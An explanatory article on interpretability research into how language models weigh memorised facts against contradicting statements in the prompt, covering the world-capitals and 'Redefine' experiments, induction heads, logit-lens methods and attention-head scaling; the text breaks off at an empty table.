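# How stored facts and contradicting prompts compete inside language models

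## How a language model recalls a fact and how it copies from its prompt

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It draws on what it learned in training, including many facts about the world, and on the text of the prompt. The two usually agree, but they conflict in the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can finish the sentence with "Apple", the answer from training, or with "Google", the answer in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 10,000 prompts of this form and traced both answers inside two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They call "Apple" the factual token and "Google" the counterfactual token.

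Whether a model should follow a prompt that contradicts a stored fact depends on the use. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* that the model should follow a prompt that corrects an outdated fact, but not one that contains a false statement somebody planted. There is no way to tell which case applies from the sentence about Google alone.

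Researchers used this design before they looked for the mechanism behind it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) defined a knowledge conflict as a situation where the text supplied to a model contradicts what the model learned in training. To create one, they started with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, then checked which name the model gave. In their example, the altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". A substitution conflict is a conflict of this kind, where a false answer replaces the true one and the rest of the text stays the same. The iPhone prompt is close to the smallest possible example.

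Longpre and colleagues scored models by a memorization ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers, counting only questions that the model got right on the unaltered passage. Among the T5 models of that period, the ratio rose with size from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Substitution takes little effort, works at scale, and makes clear whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes it as the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge, but notes that it can disturb the grammar. Longpre and colleagues' own graders found 84% of passages fluent after a swap with a name of the same type, compared with 98% of the originals. Substitution can also produce stranger claims than real corrections usually contain, such as a war with Taiwan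 in 1917, so the results may not carry over to more plausible contradictions.

### From text to probabilities

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Pythia-6.9B has 32. In each layer, attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A small neural network called the MLP then processes each position on its own.

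Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that a layer turns the vector x at some position into

x′ = x + a + m

where a is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. What one component writes there stays until another component writes something that cancels it. And since the final vector is a sum, one can take it apart again and ask what each term contributed, which is the basis of nearly every measurement in this field.

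At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix. The result is one score for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all tokens. When one compares two tokens the total drops out, leaving

P(Google) / P(Apple) = e^(logit of Google − logit of Apple).

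If Google's logit is 2 higher than Apple's, Google is about 7.4 times as probable as Apple, whatever the other tokens' logits are. So for the iPhone prompt, the difference between these two logits determines which of the two answers is more probable.

### The two halves of an attention head

An attention head does two separable things. It determines where to read, and it determines what to write.

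To choose where to read, an attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can read. Positions whose keys match the query better get higher scores, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The head then computes a value vector at each position, averages the value vectors using these weights, and maps the average back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the query and key matrices affect the first step only through their product (the QK circuit), and that the value and output matrices affect the second only through theirs (the OV circuit). Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of what it reads.

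For the iPhone prompt, a picture of attention weights may show a head attending strongly to "Google", but it doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers Google's logit, because that depends on OV and the picture only shows the effect of QK. The few heads that determine the result in GPT-2 include some that raise Google's logit and some that lower it.

### Recall: from the subject to the last position

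In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact enters the computation, using a method they call causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stored all its internal vectors. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one vector from the first run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

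Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the vector at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, whereas attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take a representation of the subject as input and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last token of the prompt.

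Causal tracing shows which vectors matter but reveals little about how information travels between them. To study this movement, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked the last position from attending to chosen words over a band of neighbouring layers and measured how the answer's probability changed. They used the same GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with about 1,200 questions for each that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: Apple). In their account, recall has three steps.

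1. Early MLPs enrich the subject's last token with associated facts. When Geva and colleagues translated the vector at "Iron Man" into vocabulary, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing the early MLPs cut this share by about 88%; zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.
2. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, and the damage peaked at earlier layers than the damage from blocking the subject.
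3. Attention in the middle and upper layers extracts the wanted attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the questions in GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote an output whose top token was the model's answer; for MLPs the figure was 31.3%.

The third step, extraction, selects the answer as well as moving it. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens when scored by the subject's vector, and in the attention output it ranked first. In 30.2% of these extractions, Geva and colleagues also found a head whose weights mapped the subject to the attribute, so the attention heads seem to store some of the facts themselves. On this account, "Apple" is one of many associations retrieved at the word "iPhone", and an attention head in a late layer selects it once information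 from "was developed by" has reached the end of the prompt.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing weights outside the places where localization methods find a fact can still change it. This weakens the claim that a fact sits in one layer more than it weakens the claim about the route the fact takes through the model. The route also varies with the model family. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar causal structure in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on the Qwen architecture, factual associations sit more in attention than in the MLPs. The sequence of early MLPs followed by late attention is therefore best taken as a description of GPT-style models, which the best-known conflict experiments used.

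### Copying: induction heads

Copying needs no stored fact. Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in models with only two layers and no MLPs, and named its main part the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition now in use, based on how a head behaves on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of the world cannot help. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

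The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. In the iPhone prompt, the head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, which adds to the vector at "Google" the information that the previous token was "by". The prompt also ends in "by". At that last position, the QK half of the induction head matches tokens that followed "by", and the best match is "Google". The OV half then writes "Google" into the residual stream at the last position, raising the logit for "Google". The same mechanism would copy "Apple", "Toyota" or a nonsense string, whether or not the first sentence was true.

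Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability of small attention-only models to use earlier text. By their own account, their evidence for large models with MLPs was mainly correlational. Later work has partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing every induction head in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their prediction of synthetic sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above chance, and zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in a simplified model that movement along only three directions in weight space accounts for the head's appearance during training. These findings do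 not establish that induction heads do the copying in every conflict prompt, where the wording may not repeat so exactly.

Recall and copying therefore both end with attention heads writing to the last position, where their contributions add up. Researchers disagree about whether "competition" is the right word for this.

### Reading the contributions

The logit lens is the simplest way to look inside a model. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if the model ended there, to produce logits. In GPT-2, these logits tend to get closer to the model's final prediction with each layer.

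The readings are unreliable in early layers, and in some models they are unreliable throughout. The unembedding matrix is suited to the last layer's output, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average output differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models the paper compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. The paper's proposed fix, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction to each layer's output before decoding it.

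*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports decoding accuracies in middle layers of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 for the raw lens and 0.30 to 0.36 for a tuned one. The tuned lens also showed one computation starting six layers earlier, so a raw reading can make a process seem to start later than it does. Even a good reading of an early layer may reveal little about the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B and found that over 75% of first-layer top guesses came from the ten most common tokens, and that later layers changed about 80% of those guesses. Neither lens shows what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes the logit lens as correlational for this reason.

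Logit attribution applies the same translation to one component's output instead of the whole stream. Multiply what a head writes at the last position by the unembedding matrix, and the result is the amount the head adds to each token's logit (up to a common scale that the final normalisation sets). Ortu and colleagues reduce this to one number per component, here called the counterfactual margin: its contribution to the counterfactual token's logit minus its contribution to the factual token's. With invented figures for two heads:

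Head A adds 1.5 to Google and 0.5 to Apple, for a margin of 1.5 − 0.5 = +1.0. Head B adds −1.1 to Google and −0.1 to Apple, for a margin of −1.1 − (−0.1) = −1.0.

Head A favours the prompt and head B favours the fact, by equal amounts. Head B does so by lowering Apple slightly and Google a lot. A negative margin can therefore come from a head that recalls the truth or from one that only suppresses the false answer, and telling them apart requires looking at the two contributions separately. The margin also measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later components.

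### Changing them

Researchers have to interfere with a component to learn whether it matters. Ablation removes the component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because later layers may depend on the component's usual level of output, which the average preserves.

Scaling is a graded version of removal. It multiplies something by a number α, where 1 changes nothing, 0 removes it and a negative value reverses its sign. Yu and colleagues scale a head's value vectors, which changes the head's whole output, whichever positions it attends to. Ortu and colleagues scale only the attention weight from the last position to the counterfactual token. They do this after the softmax, so the other weights stay the same and the scaled weight can exceed 1. With α = 5, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5. Geva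 and colleagues block attention before the softmax, so the remaining weights increase to keep the total at 1. The two scaling methods have nearly the same effect on a head that attends almost entirely to one token, but the same α can have quite different effects on a head that spreads its attention.

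## The world capitals experiment: one attention head and 62,992 prompts

Capitals are convenient test facts because nearly every country has only one and language models have memorised most of them. Yu and colleagues built prompts that each contain a false statement ("The capital of Poland is London.") followed by a question about the same country ("Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"). They took 248 countries and their capitals, added six alternative names, and paired each country with other countries' capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts (254 × 248). The model then generated a full sentence. The researchers counted a sentence containing "Warsaw" as a memorised answer and one containing "London" as an in-context answer. These correspond to the factual and counterfactual tokens in the iPhone prompt, but the score depends on several generated tokens instead of only the next one.

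### Model size and frequency

Yu and colleagues ran the prompts through Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and through the four GPT-2 models. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents, so they could count how often each country and city appears in its training text. They sorted the names into ten bins, from the rarest tenth to the most common. Beijing is in the top bin for capitals, and the capital of Akrotiri and Dhekelia, a British territory on Cyprus, is in the bottom one. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the Pile counts only approximate how often each name appears in it.

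The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its real capital despite the contradicting prompt. Larger models gave more memorised answers. This increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most often, and extended to rarer ones only at larger model sizes.

The false city's frequency mattered too. Models accepted an obscure city such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than Beijing. This is harder to explain, because what a model has stored about Poland doesn't depend on which city the prompt names. The reason may be that famous cities have stronger associations of their own. "Beijing" is strongly tied to China, so calling it the capital of Poland contradicts stored facts about both Poland and Beijing, while Palikir has few associations to contradict.

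These are correlations, and well-known countries differ from obscure ones in ways other than frequency. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, varied frequency directly. They trained a small model on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each document described the same people twice, so the model could learn to copy details from the first description into the second. They then gave it prompts that contradicted what it had learned. When some people appeared far more often than others in training, the model came to rely more on memory than on the prompt for the most frequent 5%. It kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%, including some people whose details it could recall when nothing contradicted them.

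Frequency had this effect only if the training documents sometimes contradicted themselves. With consistent documents, the model mostly followed the prompt, regardless of its confidence in the stored fact. Corrupting 1% of the details in the first descriptions was enough to change that, presumably because copying never led to a mistake when the documents were consistent.

Larger models copy unrelated words from the prompt more readily, even though statements that bear on the question influence them less. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how much preceding text raises a word's logit in Cerebras-GPT models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 on average in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. An unrelated word placed before the question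 ("Calculator.") raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. The Pythia models showed the same two trends.

### Choosing one head out of 384

Yu and colleagues used logit attribution to find out where in the network the preference arises. Pythia-1.4B, the model they examined most closely, has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. For each head, they subtracted its contribution to the in-context city's logit from its contribution to the memorised city's logit. This difference is the counterfactual margin with the sign reversed.

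Yu and colleagues used 200 prompts to choose the head: 100 that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the prompt, with ten of each kind from every frequency bin. The heads' contributions varied widely between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured the memorised city (memory heads) or the in-context city (context heads). They then multiplied each candidate's value vectors by a range of values of α and kept the head that changed the most answers in the intended direction, so the choice rests on intervention as well as attribution. The 200 prompts are 0.3% of the full set, so tuning to them can't explain the results on all 62,992, although every prompt has the same wording.

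The paper uses 15.7 (head 7 of layer 15) as the memory head. It calls the context head 19.14 where it reports the scaling results, 19.12 in a list of the chosen heads, and 19.4 in the analysis of the head's weights. The context head scaled in the experiment was probably 19.14.

As with any margin, the label "memory head" leaves open whether the head raises Warsaw or lowers London.

### Turning the head down and up

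Multiplying the value vectors of head 15.7 by −0.7 had by far the largest effect. Across all prompts, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88%, and an appendix caption gives the multiplier as −1.5.) The frequency effect also disappeared, and the model followed the prompt about equally often for well-known and obscure countries. Either the advantage of well-known countries comes largely through this head, or reversing the head has an effect strong enough to hide that advantage.

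Setting α = −0.7 reverses the head's output and scales it to 70% of its usual strength, so the head lowers the logits it would otherwise raise. The experiment shows that counteracting the memorised answer at this one head is enough to change what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model needs the head to recall a capital.

The replies changed in form, too. Before the intervention 31% of them named neither city, and most of these just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Afterwards only about 10% named neither. In net terms, then, about 39 of the 60 points that in-context answers gained came from memorised answers, and the other 21 came from replies that had named no city at all. (Yu and colleagues write that 83% of the repeated-country replies turned into memorised answers. With only 4% memorised answers left in total, they must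 mean in-context ones.)

With the head reversed, the number of replies that began "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those gave the false city. These false answers made up nearly all the in-context answers. The model was mostly copying the first sentence of its prompt, including the false capital. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt, but they leave this to be tested.

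Shifting answers towards the memorised city was much harder. Boosting head 15.7 raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%, and reversing the context head also had little effect. Boosting the context head raised in-context answers by 12 points but lowered memorised ones by about 20, so some replies gave neither city.

Yu and colleagues think the asymmetry may arise because MLPs hold much of the stored knowledge, so scaling attention alone is not enough. This fits the account of recall by Geva and colleagues, in which a late head extracts what early MLPs have added to the subject's vector. Scaling up such a head's output amplifies everything it extracts, including associations other than the capital. The asymmetry may also arise because recall depends on a few heads and copying on many. Reversing one head could then disable recall, but no single head could outweigh the copying. In the 20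 prompts that Yu and colleagues plotted individually, single memory heads did stand out more than single context heads.

### A head that writes place names

Yu and colleagues also looked at the weights of head 15.7 to see what it can write. Singular value decomposition splits the head's OV matrix into pairs of directions, ordered by strength. The head reads one direction in each pair and writes the other. Multiplying a written direction by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the top tokens indicate what that direction is about.

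For head 15.7, one of the five strongest directions gave "Italian", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", and another gave "Guatemala", "Tampa" and "Brazil". Some weaker directions gave "Greece" with "Athens" and "Japan" with "Tokyo". Several others gave only letter combinations such as "WA" and "WS". The same analysis of a context head, here numbered 19.4, gave punctuation and word fragments. Yu and colleagues conclude that head 15.7 handles geography and does not represent anything as general as truthfulness.

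That seems right, but the lists are weaker evidence of what the head does than they look. A direction's sign is arbitrary in this decomposition, so a list shows which words the head affects but not whether it promotes or suppresses them in a given prompt. Yu and colleagues also found that scaling a second head, 11.11, had a similar effect on the answers even though its directions formed no readable groups, so a head evidently doesn't need a geographical vocabulary to have this effect.

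The vocabulary suggests a simple explanation for why the replies changed form. If a head normally promotes place names, reversing it makes a reply less likely to open with one. When the reply opens with "The capital of" instead, the model is already repeating the prompt's first sentence and can go on copying to the end. If this is right, some of the 60-point gain comes from how the reply begins, not from any choice between Warsaw and London.

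The head that controlled answers about capitals didn't control answers about facts in general. Yu and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues with facts about companies, people, languages and many other subjects. They selected facts that the model got right when nothing contradicted them, added contradictions, and applied the same heads and multipliers without further tuning. Both memorised and in-context answers became less common, and invalid answers became more common, so reversing the head mainly made the model's answers worse.

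### The rerun on 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural half of the study in September 2026, but not the scaling of heads. They tested 31 models: seven Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models, eleven Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion) and nine Ministral-3 models (up to 14 billion). They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders and countries' official languages.

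Larger models still tended to give the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was +0.48 for capitals, and between +0.77 and +0.81 for sports, authors, headquarters and founders. Within model families, though, larger models were not always more resistant to the false capital. In a test that directly compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, Pythia-2.8B, the largest Pythia that Yu and colleagues tried, was the most resistant of its family. It preferred the false capital in 29% of prompts, compared with 54% for Pythia-6.9B and 51% for Pythia-12B.

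A model that rarely gives the memorised answer may be following the prompt, or it may never have learned the fact. To separate the two, Fouilhé and colleagues tested the models on the same facts with no contradiction in the prompt ("The capital of Poland is"). Across all six kinds of fact, Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, produced the right author for any book. When such a model repeats a false author from its prompt, no memorised answer is competing with the prompt. Part of the size effect for authors and founders must therefore come from larger models having learned more of the facts.

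The models recalled capitals much better. Those with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more right, so their answers to contradicting prompts do reflect a conflict between the stored fact and the prompt. Pythia-1.4B probably knows around 85% of the capitals, yet boosting head 15.7 raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%, so missing knowledge explains at most a small part of the head's asymmetry.

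The frequency effect held for most of the 31 models, though Fouilhé and colleagues used a looser measure of frequency, a general word-frequency list, because the makers of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 do not publish their training data. By their criterion, 17 models showed the effect clearly and another seven showed it weakly. In Pythia-12B, memorised answers rose from 10.9% for the rarest tenth of countries to 74.5% for the most common. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, the figures were 11.4% and 9.3%. The two 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models showed no frequency effect either. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) had already suggested that the effect was modest. For open questions, it found a correlation of only −0.23 between an entity's frequency in the Pile and how easily a prompt swayed the model's answers about it.

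Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the exceptions. Word frequency may not reflect Qwen3's training data well. Or, because Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, even obscure countries may have appeared often enough for it to store their capitals firmly.

Work on recall without any conflict makes the second reason plausible. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models the quality q of the references roughly followed

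q = σ(a·log P + b·log S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, a, b and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The slope of this curve is proportional to q(1 − q). Frequency thus matters most when quality is around one half and hardly at all once it is near 1. If large Qwen3 models are near the top of such a curve for capitals, the frequency effect should fade.

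A third possibility is that memorised answers were too rare for an effect to show. Under this template, the post-trained Qwen3-14B gave them in fewer than 3% of cases for every group of countries. But its base version gave them in 21% to 32% of cases and showed no upward trend either, so their rarity can't be the whole explanation.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. On average, the share fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. For book authors, it fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. Kim and colleagues found that instruction tuning made both of the models they compared follow the prompt more often, cutting memorised answers from 87% to 18% in Pythia-6.9B and from 55% to 21% in OLMo-7B. The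 Qwen3 and Ministral-3 figures may not describe how these models behave in normal use, because the rerun gave every model plain text without its usual chat format and only ten tokens to answer, which suits reasoning models badly.

### The wording of the question

The largest effect in the rerun came from rewording the question. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and varied only the question, using five wordings. Qwen3-14B favored the real capital in 0% of prompts with the original question-and-answer form and in 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. In the Pythia family, the gap between the best and worst wording grew from 22.6 points in the smallest model to 89.8 in the largest, while in GPT-2 it never exceeded 16.4. Wording also mattered in reruns with Redefine prompts.

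This limits what one can conclude from a single template. Qwen3-32B seems to answer almost entirely from the prompt under one wording and almost entirely from memory under another, so a claim such as "larger models rely more on memory" needs to specify the wording tested. The same limit applies to results for head 15.7, which Yu and colleagues tuned on one form of question. Later experiments found heads that favour memory in one kind of prompt and the context in another.

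Other changes to the prompt give some idea of how the copying works. Pythia-160M preferred London in 96% of prompts with the original first sentence and in 97% when that sentence read "is not London", as one would expect from induction heads. In Pythia-12B, the same change reduced the share from 51% to 9%. Stating the falsehood twice raised the in-context share to between 85% and 97% at every Pythia size.

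Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's in-context share from 29% to 93%. When the same passage came before the statement, so that the false capital was right before the question, the share was only 41%. If the model simply copied whatever was most recent, the second arrangement should have produced the higher share. Such filler had inconsistent effects outside Pythia, and in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3 it lowered the in-context share by 38.8 points. A coherent conflict, where a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supports the false answer, shifted models more reliably. It raised the in-context share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

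### How much certainty matters in chat models

Pythia and GPT-2 are base models, but people mostly use assistants. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five assistants in May 2026 on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Jeripity Venkata used the monthly Wikipedia views of each fact's subject, which ranged from 27 to 492,490, to estimate how well a model should know the fact, and split the questions into three equal groups by views.

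Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they mixed three situations. In the first, the model is given only a contradicting text. In the second, it has already answered the question before it is given the contradiction. In the third, the instructions state which source to use. The table gives the share of replies that repeated the false answer. Its last column covers a separate sample of 100 questions from all three groups.

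| Model | False sentence alone, best-known facts | After the model's own answer, least-known facts | After the model's own answer, best-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
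| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the false sentence came alone, four of the five models repeated it almost regardless of how popular the fact was. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, partly because some of the false answers were absurd (one made an Assyrian king the father of the American senator Rand Paul). After a model had given its own answer in an earlier turn, popularity made a difference of 21 to 31 points in every model except Gemini. Instructions had a larger effect than popularity in most of the models. All five repeated the false answer every time when told to rely only on the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely repeated it, but DeepSeek still did in most cases.

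So certainty about a fact does affect what these models answer, but only in some set-ups, and usually by less than an explicit instruction does. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any contradiction, and the main analysis does not separate the facts they knew from those they didn't. Some of the difference between famous and obscure facts may therefore come from whether the models had stored the facts at all. Fouilhé and colleagues added their recall check for this reason.

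In one variant, where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata separated the questions the model had originally got wrong from those it had got right. Llama repeated the false answer for 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no reliable difference, but three of them, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, repeated the false answer over 90% of the time in both groups, so there was little room for a difference.

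## The Redefine experiment: tracing the true and the false answer through GPT-2 and Pythia

Yu and colleagues did not settle whether a memory head promotes the true answer or suppresses the false one, and the head they chose for capitals did not work on other kinds of fact. Ortu and colleagues studied the same problem with prompts on a wider range of subjects. They noticed the other study only in December 2023, when their own was nearly finished. They measured each head's effect on the two answers separately and found that the two heads in GPT-2 small that most favour the true answer do so by suppressing the false one.

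Ortu and colleagues also introduced the term "competition of mechanisms". Earlier research had mostly studied one mechanism at a time, either factual recall, which they place in the MLPs, or copying, which they attribute to induction heads. Studying their competition means tracing both through the model to find out how one comes to dominate the prediction. They use the two tokens as proxies for the two mechanisms, counting a rise in Apple's logit as recall and a rise in Google's as copying. This is convenient but imprecise, because anything that lowers Google's logit makes Apple more likely to win, whether or not the model has recalled anything.

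### The prompts and the starting point

The prompts come from CounterFact, which pairs each of its nearly 22,000 sentence openings with a true continuation and a plausible false one. Ortu and colleagues kept facts that had single-token answers and that the model completed correctly without a contradicting statement. They selected 10,000 for GPT-2 small and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, and the published dataset, francescortu's *comp-mech*, has one file for each model. Every prompt follows the pattern of the iPhone example, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The second sentence repeats the first verbatim up to the answer, which makes the prompt nearly ideal for an induction head.

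The selection did not work as described. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that the true answer was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the GPT-2 facts and 9,137 of the Pythia facts.

In GPT-2 small, the false answer had a higher logit than the true one in 96% of the prompts. Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer far more often, in about 30% of its prompts. Some of this gap may come from the models having different prompt sets. When the paper first reports the 96%, it calls copying the "correct mechanism", presumably because the prompt asks for a redefinition, but it later treats the same figure as an error rate to reduce.

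### Where each answer appears

Ortu and colleagues began with the largest units, whole layers. They applied the logit lens at every position after every layer and averaged the logits of the two answers over all prompts. (GPT-2 small's layers are numbered from 0, so its last layer is layer 11.)

The true answer appeared early, at the subject. The layer 0 MLP raised its average logit there from 3.3 to 13.1 in the first sentence and from 9.7 to 13.5 in the second. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' account of recall. The false answer appeared at its own position, the word "Google" in the first sentence. Its average logit there was 19.8 after the first attention block, and in most prompts its logit was the highest of all 50,000 tokens.

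These early readings are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits, so in early layers the lens tends to return whatever word is at the position. "Google" should therefore score high at the word "Google" regardless of how the model later uses it. The true answer should also score high at the subject when the subject contains it, as "Nintendo DS Lite" contains "Nintendo". *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the subject contains the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can give a misleading measure of a word's importance in early layers. The pattern doesn't hold in Pythia, where Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true answer's logit was notably low at the subject and higher at the words that state the relation in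 the first sentence ("was developed by"), especially the last one.

The readings at the last position are more informative because the prediction comes from there. In GPT-2 small, the logit for Google began to climb steeply after the first four attention blocks. It overtook the logit for Apple, peaked at about 30 at layer 10 and fell slightly at layer 11. Information about both answers had reached the last position after six or seven layers. The small fall at layer 11 was the first sign that something in the last layers works against copying the answer from the prompt.

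### Attention blocks and MLPs

To find out which components write this information, Ortu and colleagues next computed the counterfactual margin of each attention block's and each MLP's output at the last position.

The attention blocks had margins near zero up to layer 4. From layer 5 to layer 10 they favoured the false answer, with a peak of about +1.4 at layer 9. At layer 11 the margin was about −0.8, the only sizeable margin in the network that favoured the fact. The MLPs stayed near zero until layer 8 and then favoured the false answer, with a maximum of about +0.75 around layers 9 and 10. Taken at face value, a margin of +1.4 multiplies the odds of Google over Apple by about four, and a margin of −0.8 cuts them by slightly more than half. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced these figures closely, with attention peaks of about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9 and an MLP maximum of about 0.7.

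So most of the difference between the two answers at the last position comes from attention, but MLPs could still be important for recall. If early MLPs supply the fact at the subject, as Geva and colleagues propose, their contribution is counted entirely as that of the attention head that moves the fact to the last position, because the margin is measured there.

Attention also dominates in Pythia-6.9B, but by smaller margins and across more layers. Ortu and colleagues report that Pythia's MLPs contribute more to the true answer's logit in the last layers, whereas GPT-2 small's MLPs never favoured the true answer on average. This may be one reason why Pythia gives the true answer more often.

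### The heads for and against the copy

The same calculation works for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and a few of them account for most of the effect. L7H2 and L7H10 (heads 2 and 10 of layer 7) contribute 75% of the positive margin in their layer, and L9H6 and L9H9 contribute 65% in layer 9. L10H7 accounts for 33% of all the negative margin in the network and L11H10 for 37%, with the remaining 30% spread across the other 142 heads.

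| Model | Main heads favouring the false answer | Main heads favouring the true answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
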